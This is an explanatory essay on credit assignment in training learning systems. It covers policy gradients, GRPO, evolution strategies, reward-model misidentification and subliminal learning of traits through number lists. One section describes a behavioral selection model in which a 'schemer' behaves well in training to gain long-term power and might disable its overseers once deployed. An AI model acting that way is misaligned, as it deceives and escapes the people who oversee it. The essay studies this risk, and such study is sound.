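Some newer driving models explain their decisions in words, but those explanations may not give the real causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 7,285 questions about which objects in a street scene were affecting the car. For example, a green light might be why the car is moving, a pedestrian might become relevant by stepping off the pavement, and a parked van might not matter. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. A model's score had no significant correlation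 with how accurately it predicted the car's path.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, removed objects from videos of accidents. Models that had learned to reason about what would have prevented the accident changed their decisions roughly as often when an irrelevant object was removed as when the cause was removed. People changed theirs only when the cause was removed.

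### What a sampled action reveals

Butlin's point that learning from reward is sensitive to the consequences of outputs suggests a way out, because a learner that tries braking and not braking can find out which one avoids the pedestrian. The simplest methods of this kind are policy gradients, which raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed:

change in parameter = step size × (reward − baseline) × slope

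The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with the parameter. Subtracting the baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, reduces the noise without affecting the average change. The formula never differentiates the reward, so it works whether the reward comes from a chess game, a human judgement or a known function.

Suppose a program makes two independent choices, A and B, each of which comes out as 0 or 1 like a fair coin. The reward equals A, and B has no effect on it. Each choice has its own parameter, which controls the odds of a 1, and the baseline is one half. The slope for each choice is then its outcome minus one half. Leaving out the step size, the credit is:

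| A | B | Reward − baseline | Credit for A's parameter | Credit for B's parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Every sample makes A = 1 more likely, even when A came out as 0, because a lower-than-expected reward makes whatever the program did less likely. B gets as much credit as A in any one sample, even though it didn't cause the reward, but the sign of that credit varies and it averages to zero over many samples.

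Now suppose the program chooses A first, and B then copies A nine times out of ten, so B correlates strongly with the reward. If B has its own parameters, one for when A is 1 and one for when A is 0, the slope compares B's outcome with what was likely given A. B's credit is 0.05 when it copies A and −0.45 when it doesn't, so its average credit is still 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0. A cruder rule that treated B as a fair coin would give it an average of 0.2, nearly as much as A.

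If B comes first and A usually copies it, B does affect the reward. The slope for B is again its outcome minus one half, and its average credit is 0.2. The method can therefore distinguish a cause from a correlate by using the order of the choices and the probability of each one. Supervised learning could not do this from the outcomes alone.

This protects B's parameters, but B's behaviour can still change. As training makes A = 1 nearly certain, a B that copies A will be 1 about 90 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. B = 1 becomes more common without helping, just as the thumping of hearts did.

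Shared parameters can have the same effect even when B doesn't depend on A, as with the mushroom and the lampshade. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds for both coins. B's part of the credit still averages zero, but A's part raises the parameter. With a step size of 1, the first average update raises the chance of a 1 from 50 to 56 per cent for both coins. This is the usual case in neural networks, where nearly all choices share parameters.

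Noise is the other difficulty, as it was for random mutations. If the program also made 1,000 useless choices, each with its own parameter, their credits in one sample would together move the parameters about 32 times as far as A's credit would. Averaging over about 1,000 samples would make the two movements equal in size. This is Minsky's credit problem again, although the credits for useless choices now cancel out over many samples.

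Exploration also can't separate features that always occur together, like the colour and position of the treasure door. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* cites CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of looking for it.

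### One score for a whole response

For a language model, each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that solves a mathematics problem may produce thousands of tokens before a program checks the answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method for such models, samples several responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, who compare it with training by random variation, give the formula:

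credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct one gets a credit of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the credit is undefined, and the group provides no information about which responses were better.

GRPO then gives every token in a response the same credit. Suppose the correct response begins with a pleasantry and contains an arithmetic slip that a later step corrects. The pleasantry, the slip and the correction all get +2.65. Over many samples, slips should turn up more often in wrong answers, so their average credit should be negative. But a training run uses a limited number of samples, and the update for a useful step also changes parameters that other behaviours use. In the version that Ba and colleagues describe, GRPO also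 averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a correct answer of 100 tokens counts ten times as much as one in a correct answer of 1,000.

Training from reward doesn't necessarily undo what a model has learned by imitation. Oh and Lee first trained their models on examples either with or without the reasoning about how to prevent accidents. A version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters correctly chose to stop in 45.7 per cent of the cases that called for it when trained with the reasoning, compared with 21.7 per cent without. But it correctly kept its speed less often, in 45.1 per cent of cases compared with 59.3. After reward training with GRPO, the difference for stopping was still 24 percentage points, and the difference for keeping speed had grown from 14 to 23. Their version of GRPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which probably helps to preserve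 such habits.

### Estimating what each choice contributed

Waiting for B's credit to cancel is a slow way to discover that B did nothing. It would be quicker to ask what the reward would have been if B had come out differently and A had stayed the same. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues did this for teams in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, published in 2018. Their method, COMA, was for groups of units in the combat game StarCraft, which share a single reward, so that one unit can get credit for another's good move. COMA trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict the reward from everyone's actions. Each unit's credit is:

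credit = predicted reward − average predicted reward over that unit's possible actions

The average holds the other units' actions fixed and weights each alternative by how likely the unit was to choose it. If A and B are two units and the critic is accurate, B's credit is zero in every sample, not just on average.

The critic has to learn from data, however. If B had copied A in every game so far, a critic that predicted the reward from B would fit those games perfectly but give a wrong estimate of what would have happened without B. COMA moves the problem of spurious correlates from the policy to the critic, where continued exploration can correct it.

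Meulemans, Schug and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, which introduced a method called COCOA. It asks how much more likely an action made the outcome than the learner's usual behaviour would have:

contribution = probability of the outcome given the action / usual probability of the outcome − 1

In the coin example, a reward of 1 usually has a probability of one half. That reward is certain when A is 1, so the contribution of A = 1 is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. B leaves the probability at one half, so its contribution is zero.

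Whether B appears to have contributed depends on what counts as the outcome. An earlier method used the state in which the reward arrived. If that state includes a record of both coins, B = 1 doubles the probability of reaching the state "A is 1 and B is 1", from a quarter to a half. B then appears to have contributed, although it affected only a part of the state unrelated to the reward. Meulemans and colleagues showed that this often makes the earlier method as noisy as an ordinary policy gradient. They instead measured contributions to the reward itself, or to learned features of whatever was rewarding.

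Brains may face the same problem, since neurons that share inputs tend to fire together, and a useless neuron can correlate strongly with reward. In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* (2023), Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording proposed that a neuron could estimate its own effect on reward by comparing occasions when its input only just passed the threshold for firing with occasions when it only just fell short. These occasions should be very similar except for whether the neuron fired, so any difference in reward is likely to be caused by the firing. Economists use the same reasoning when they compare students just above and just below the cut-off for a scholarship. Lansdell and Kording's evidence comes from simulations, so it shows only that neurons could learn this way.

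Counterfactual experiments are fairly easy with language models, because a computer can return to any point in a response and continue from there again. VinePPO (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) does this at each step of a solution. If 3 of 10 continuations from just before a step reach the right answer, and 8 of 10 from just after it do, the step gets a credit of +0.5. A pleasantry would barely change the success rate, so it would get almost no credit. On mathematics problems, VinePPO did better than a standard method that uses a critic, and the researchers found that the critic's estimates of which steps were promising were often poor. The extra continuations take computing time, but VinePPO needed fewer updates.

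Another 2025 paper, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, kept the credit the same but trained Qwen models only on the 20 per cent of tokens where the model had been least certain what to write next. These were often words such as "however" or "suppose", after which the reasoning could go in several directions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this worked about as well as training on every token, and for one with 32 billion it worked better. The result suggests that the credit given to most tokens is close to useless, though a model's uncertainty about a token doesn't show that the token mattered.

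### When the reward is a prediction

All these methods identify what caused the reward, which may not be what the engineer wanted. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for success, so engineers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of attempts. Like any supervised learner, the reward model can pick up spurious correlates.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated robot tasks. They had a true reward for each task, which they used to generate more than 50,000 preferences. They trained a reward model on the preferences, then trained a robot to maximise either the learned reward or the true one.

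| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the person from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the head, at a negative distance, scored better than one in the mouth. No recorded comparison had penalised this error, and the robot found it by exploring.

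The robot's exploration correctly identified actions that raised the learned reward, and in all three tasks the reward model gave the resulting behaviour a higher score than the behaviour of the robot trained on the true reward. Sampling actions tests what causes a high score, so more effective sampling will exploit any correlate in the scoring more thoroughly. In the reaching task, removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved the robot's performance but raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs only slightly.

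### Random rewards

If the reward is itself a coin flip, unrelated to anything the program did, the credit for both A and B averages zero. A policy gradient should then learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues reported something different in *Spurious Rewards* in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and a variety of rewards, and measured its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems:

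| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers might still favour sensible reasoning, but a random reward doesn't favour any response over another. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

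The proposed explanation starts from Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were more accurate when it used code. During training, the share of responses that used code rose from 65 per cent to over 90, even with spurious rewards, so something in the training was strengthening this tendency.

Shao and colleagues traced this to clipping, which GRPO uses to keep updates small. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, GRPO stops pushing it up until the next batch of responses. If the proportion is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the credit no longer averages zero. When they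 removed the effect of clipping, random rewards stopped producing a consistent gain.

If this is right, code became more common because it was already common, and the reward did not influence which behaviour grew. Accuracy would then have improved because code happened to help this model. The same process would have lowered accuracy in a model whose habits were bad for mathematics.

Later work has disputed the size of the gain. In a 2025 article, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pointed out that several papers, including the one described above, had reported lower starting accuracies for Qwen than other evaluations had found. Some of the apparent gain could come from learning to present answers in the format the test expected.

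Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in the same test set. It completed the rest word for word more than half the time, which a model would be unlikely to do without having seen the problems before. It could almost never do this for problems published after the model was released. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems instead, correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, but random rewards did not.

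*Exploration vs Exploitation*, a paper from December 2025, also questions the clipping account. It finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model more certain of its answers, but that this is not enough to make it more accurate. It argues that random rewards can help models that have not memorised the test, so memorisation may not be the whole explanation either.

An improvement after training doesn't establish that the reward taught the model something, because some models improve on some tests whatever the reward. A fairer test is to compare the result with a second run that uses random rewards. On those 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers, 7.7 more than when rewarded at random.

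## The same language models trained by random variation and by gradients

GRPO samples different responses and uses backpropagation to calculate how each parameter affected their probabilities. Evolution strategies instead try different parameters and score each model as a whole, much as natural selection acts on whole organisms, without calculating what any one parameter did. In 2026, several research groups trained the same language models with both methods. Their experiments are the closest so far to a direct test of whether selection among whole variants carries more free riders than gradients do.

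### One update of evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to apply the method to all the parameters of language models with billions of them. One update goes like this:

1. Make 30 copies of the model. In each copy, draw a random number for every parameter and add a small multiple of it to that parameter.
2. Give all the copies the same problems and record each copy's average reward.
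3. Turn the rewards into scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that better-than-average copies get positive scores.
4. Change each parameter of the original model by this amount:

change = step size × average over the copies of (score × random number)

The next update starts from the altered model, with 30 new copies.

Suppose there are two copies with two parameters each, and only the first parameter affects the reward. The random numbers are 0.8 and 0.5 in the first copy, and −0.4 and −1.1 in the second. The first copy earns more, so it scores +1 and the second scores −1. If we leave out the step size, the first parameter moves by ½ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6 and the second by ½ (0.5 + 1.1) = 0.8. The second parameter moves further, even though it doesn't affect the reward, because the two copies happened to differ more in it.

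With 30 copies, such coincidences are weaker but still common. The random numbers for a useless parameter typically correlate with the scores at about ±0.18 (1/√30), so the parameter moves by about 0.18 of the step size. This is a correlated response like the one in Lande's equation, except that the correlation comes from the small sample.

### Similar accuracy, very different changes

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on four tasks with 200 training problems each. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The others were mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry, and yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. When they trained the model on each task separately, its accuracy was as follows:

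| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The methods reached similar accuracy, but the researchers estimate that 100 steps of evolution strategies took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 steps took 11 times as much.

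Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies per task. They measured how far its parameters had moved by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After Countdown, this distance was 87.28 for evolution strategies and 1.00 for GRPO.

They also counted the parameters that had moved by no more than 0.00001, which made up 3.8 per cent of the total under evolution strategies and 88.0 per cent under GRPO. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of parameters get a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO, so the 88.0 per cent shouldn't be read as the share of parameters that GRPO gave no credit. Most of the resulting steps are too small to show up in the 16-bit numbers that the model computes with, which can't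 represent a change of less than about 1/256 of a weight's value.

The count also depends on the threshold. Spread evenly over 4 billion parameters, a length of 1.00 is 0.000016 per parameter, which is close to the threshold, while a length of 87.28 is 0.0014. Much of the contrast therefore reflects how far the models moved rather than how many parameters were involved. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounts for 16-bit rounding and finds that 53.8 per cent of the weights were unchanged in one model trained with GRPO. The optimiser also affects the count. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent leaves more weights unchanged than AdamW, a version of Adam, probably because AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

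Stable rank is better evidence that GRPO's changes were more concentrated, because it doesn't depend on the size of the changes. It is roughly the number of independent directions that a change to a table of weights covers. After training on Countdown, it averaged 1,100 for evolution strategies and 60 for GRPO.

The extra movement may have affected what the model did on other tasks. After each round of training, Hoy and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of the model's answers had shifted on all four tasks. The average shift on the other three tasks, as a fraction of the shift on the task being trained, was 0.53 with evolution strategies and 0.23 with GRPO. But they had only three runs of each method, and the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.11, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

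The ratio also may not show how small a shift is. In the median run, training on mathematics with evolution strategies shifted the chemistry answers by 0.313 and the mathematics answers by only 0.080. GRPO shifted the two by similar amounts, but both shifts were small, at 0.010 and 0.009.

### The length of a random walk

Hoy and colleagues explain the long movement with a formula for what would happen if no parameter affected the reward at all. A useless parameter is as likely to move up as down at each step, so its movements partly cancel, and its expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Adding up the squared distances of all the parameters gives:

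squared length = step size² × parameters × steps / population

Here the population is the number of copies. With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 copies, the squared length is 7,500 and the length is about 87. The exact number of parameters, 4.02 billion, gives these predictions for the whole sequence of tasks:

| After training on | Steps so far | Predicted length | Measured length | Measured length with GRPO |
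|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula does not include the rewards, so the model would have moved about as far if each copy's reward had been decided by a coin flip, and it would have learned nothing. Almost all of the movement therefore consists of free riders, changes that persisted without helping to raise the reward.

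In longer runs of 500 steps, the squared length grew in an almost perfectly straight line, at 96 per cent of the predicted rate for Qwen and 102 per cent for a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps, although its step size was also reduced as training went on.

The two methods made changes that were almost at right angles to each other. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the two trained models in various proportions, the blends did roughly as well as the two models themselves. We would expect this if most of the difference between the models lay in directions that hardly affected the tasks.

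### Learning from variants that are all worse

The model learns even though nearly all the movement is useless. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies often improve a model without any better copies to move towards. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, some copies did better than the original early on. Later in the run every copy did worse, yet the original kept improving.

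Suppose 30 people start near the top of a foggy hill and each takes one long stride in a random direction. They may all end up lower than where they started, but the highest of them have still found the better directions. Random changes to billions of parameters are all almost exactly the same length, so every copy's score drops by a similar amount just from moving that far from the original. The remaining differences between the scores contain information about which directions are better.

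Smaller random changes to the parameters produced copies that did better than the original, but the model learned more slowly. Even tiny changes make the reward rise and fall erratically, and when the changes are small, this noise hides the differences between good and bad directions.

Much of the credit assignment then comes from averaging. The useful parts of the weighted changes point the same way, so averaging preserves them, while the useless parts point in different directions and shrink by a factor of √30. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with its change scaled down to the usual length. The model still improved, but by less. On a constant slope without noise, the best copy's direction would give about 0.37 times as much useful movement as the average direction over the same distance.

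Dailey and colleagues calculate that, even after averaging, a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the useful one. They tested whether the irrelevant movement matters by taking single updates with populations of different sizes. Beyond a certain size, larger populations made the updates shorter but didn't change how much the model improved, so the lost distance had evidently contributed nothing. With very small populations, the irrelevant movement became large enough to reduce the improvement.

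*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests why a small population can be enough. Pretraining seems to leave a language model in a broad region of low loss, where a few directions account for most of the possible improvement on a task.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-ES*, independently derived the same accumulation of irrelevant movement and tried to prevent it by limiting what could vary. They first ran GRPO up to ten times, for seven steps each, then used an evolution strategy only to decide how to combine the resulting changes. For their smallest model, the strategy searched over 960 numbers instead of about half a billion. The combined models scored up to 1 per cent higher than models trained with GRPO alone and needed 10 per cent fewer gradient updates.

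### Does the extra movement do harm?

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. With evolution strategies, the model made nearly all its progress on Countdown in the first 200 steps, but its accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, its HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO, and Abdi and colleagues blamed the forgetting on these large, widespread changes.

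Their evidence is a correlation, however. The distance from the original model grew throughout the run, but so did the time spent on the same 200 problems, and either could have caused the forgetting. They also tested only one model on one earlier ability.

Ba and colleagues think the more likely cause is overfitting, meaning the model fitted its few training problems too closely. When they trained four models on larger sets of mathematics problems, evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models largely kept their other abilities. In the three models trained on grade-school problems, average accuracy on five other tests changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 percentage points.

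Ba and colleagues also set the smallest changes back to zero, then progressively larger ones. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed most of the changes. They conclude that the improvement comes from a small set of larger changes. They may be right, but many of the large changes probably don't contribute to it either. In their smallest Qwen model, the largest 7.5 per cent of the changes accounted for 41 per cent of the squared length of the total change. In a random walk, where the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 7.5 per cent would account for about 37 per cent.

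To better test whether distance itself does harm, Hoy and colleagues pushed the original Qwen model in random directions without training it. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following fell much as they did when they pushed it along the direction evolution strategies had taken. So enough useless movement can damage a model by itself. Pushing the model the same distance in the direction GRPO had taken did more damage, but GRPO had moved it only about a hundredth as far as evolution strategies had.

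Actual training had mixed effects. Over the four tasks, accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. The score for following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Evolution strategies did more damage to the smaller Llama model, whose accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent as it was trained on the other three tasks. With GRPO, its accuracy rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent.

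Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, argue that "forgetting" isn't the right word, because performance on earlier tasks often recovers as training continues. They also found that reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. On the whole, the evidence supports Abdi and colleagues' claim that moving a model a long way can harm it, but not that evolution strategies always move it that far.

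A model can also have more free riders among its parameters and yet learn fewer unwanted behaviours. Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer questions briefly, using a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to reply with a few meaningless symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. Evolution strategies never produced this behaviour, even without a penalty. They suggest that evolution strategies are less likely to learn a trick that works only for very particular parameter values, because most of the randomly altered copies will fail at it.

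### How far the comparison goes

Evolution strategies differ from natural selection in ways that affect how free riders accumulate. No copy has offspring of its own. Instead, the next model inherits a weighted average of all 30 sets of changes, with negative weights for those of the worst copies. This averaging also differs from the shuffling of genes, although Qiu and colleagues describe evolution strategies in general as recombining the variants. All the changes in a copy get the same score, so the method can't keep the useful ones and drop the rest.

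The random changes are also new at every step. A useless parameter that moves up with the useful ones in one step may well move down in the next, so after 100 steps it has typically moved only ten times as far as in one. In an asexual population, a useless gene can stay linked to the same useful one for many generations and keep spreading. If a parameter's chance correlation with the score lasted like this, the parameter would move a hundred times as far in 100 steps as in one. These experiments could therefore understate how far free riders spread when traits stay linked.

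GRPO is also an imperfect stand-in for gradient descent. It estimates its gradient from a limited sample of responses and rewards, so some of its movement is noise. Hoy and colleagues also used it with AdamW, whose momentum and weight decay can move parameters that currently have no effect. Its total length of 1.00 after Countdown therefore includes some movement that isn't useful.

The 87-fold difference between the methods also depends on the settings. Halving the step size of evolution strategies or quadrupling the population would halve the length of the random walk over the same number of steps. By Hoy and colleagues' formula, matching GRPO's length of 1.00 by increasing the population alone would take about 226,000 copies per step instead of 30.

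## Fine-tuning studies in which traits change without being trained

A language model's behaviours share parameters, so a training step that improves one can change others, just as the lampshade's score rose when the engineer trained only on the mushroom. Since 2025, researchers have found cases of this in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. Some models became fond of wolves after training on lists of numbers, and others became hostile to people after training on insecure code.

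A trait that changes without being trained may have several explanations. It may have lowered the training loss itself. It may share parameters with another trait that did, as a single gene can make a heart both strong and loud. Or it may be one of several traits that would each have produced the training data, in which case the data did not favour it over the others.

### Motives that produce the same behaviour

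In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting what will motivate an AI system after training. It concerns cognitive patterns, meaning anything inside a model that shapes its actions, such as a goal or a habit of thought. The model's causal graph contains this chain:

pattern → actions in training → reward → the pattern's influence in deployment → long-term results

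When a pattern causes highly rewarded actions, training strengthens it, giving it more influence over what the system does once people use it. The patterns most likely to end up controlling the system are therefore those whose actions do the most to make training select them.

Several kinds of motive could do this equally well. A fitness-seeker aims at the reward or at its own influence. A schemer aims at a later consequence of these, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training to get it. A kludge has a mixture of drives towards things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing users. All of them might cheat on the same programming test, and they might differ only after deployment, when a schemer could try to disable its overseers. Fodor's problem of the flies and the dots therefore applies to motives as well.

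A small calculation shows what the reward can and cannot settle. Suppose a model decides at the start of each response whether to use a certain pattern, and uses it with probability p. A policy gradient then changes the odds, on average, in proportion to:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the pattern − average reward without it)

If the pattern raises the average reward by 0.2, the push is 0.05 when the model uses it half the time, but only 0.002 when it uses it 1 per cent of the time. Useful patterns can therefore stay rare for a long time. A pattern that helps in many tasks has an advantage over a trick that works in only one, because the pushes from all those tasks can add up. But if a schemer and a kludge would take the same actions, they would get the same reward, so the reward wouldn't push the model towards one over the other.

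The behavioral selection model leaves a lot out. An AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this could matter more than selection. Systems that share memories or communicate might also pass motives on, as people do through culture. The model also doesn't describe the more concrete ways a motive can arise, including the spread of a trait through shared parameters.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

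Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the clearest example of such spread in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

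They also proved a theorem about a single small step of gradient descent. A toy model illustrates the theorem. Its output is the sum of two measurements, each multiplied by its own weight. Training a teacher on a task input with measurements (2, 1) raises its weights by 0.2 and 0.1, which raises its output on that input by 0.5. The same weight changes also raise its output on an unrelated input, (1, −1), by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

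A student that starts with the teacher's original weights trains only to match the teacher on the unrelated input. With a step size of 0.5, its weights change by 0.05 and −0.05, which matches the teacher's output there exactly. Its output on the task input, which it never saw, rises by 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's increase from training.

To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. For one small step on the squared-error loss, this always gives:

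step size × (difference between the teacher's and student's outputs)²

Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change overall, even though its second weight moved the wrong way. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step, imitating the teacher on any inputs will lower the student's loss on the teacher's training objective or leave it the same. This depends on the two models starting with the same weights, because otherwise the difference in their outputs would partly reflect their different starting points.

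*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first step. A teacher that has moved further from its starting point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps. Their networks had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, using only the ten. The student started from the same weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, yet it recognised 55 per cent of them on average, where guessing would give about 10. (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains this kind of result with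 the tangent kernel, because a training step on noise also moves the outputs for digits.)

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average alignment of 0.0075 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was positive in 78 per cent of steps. When they removed the part of each step that also helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student learned to match the extra outputs just as quickly.

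By their formula, removing that part reduces the immediate fall in the training loss by a fraction equal to the alignment squared, or about 0.006 per cent at the average alignment. The toy student could also have matched the teacher on the unrelated input without it, by changing its weights by 0.033 and −0.067, which would have left the task output unchanged. Digit recognition spread because it shared parameters with the outputs that the student was copying, although the digit outputs themselves had no effect on the training loss.

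### What carries the trait in a language model

The explanation for language models is slightly different. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Their main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers generated by a teacher. During training, the student's activity shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt shifted little in that direction.

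Interventions supported a causal role for the vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing a trained student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. Adding the vector to a model also reduced the loss on numbers that the same model had written under the instruction, but a vector from OLMo increased the loss on Qwen's numbers.

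So the vector lowered the training loss, and training selected for it. The same vector also caused the fondness for cats in conversation, which played no part in predicting numbers. Random vectors also passed from teacher to student, but they produced no recognisable trait. Steering could not make the Qwen model prefer four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for those four did not pass through the numbers either.

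The student could have achieved a similar loss without the preference, as runs with plain stochastic gradient descent did. Only optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient, transmitted the preference. Blank and colleagues attribute this difference to a few parameters whose very large gradients dominate the plain updates. Another group has reported that plain gradient descent can also transmit the preference after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

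The effect also depends on how much of the model can change. These experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each table of them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can cover. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and the system prompt. This table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves when asked questions such as its favourite animal, compared with 8.9 per cent before training:

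| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Apparently, a weight update of intermediate rank can't reproduce the teacher's numbers without also reproducing some of its preference, while training all the weights gives the model enough freedom to separate the two. Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that a trait can spread without helping the model fit its training data, but weak evidence that this usually happens.

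### From insecure code to general misalignment

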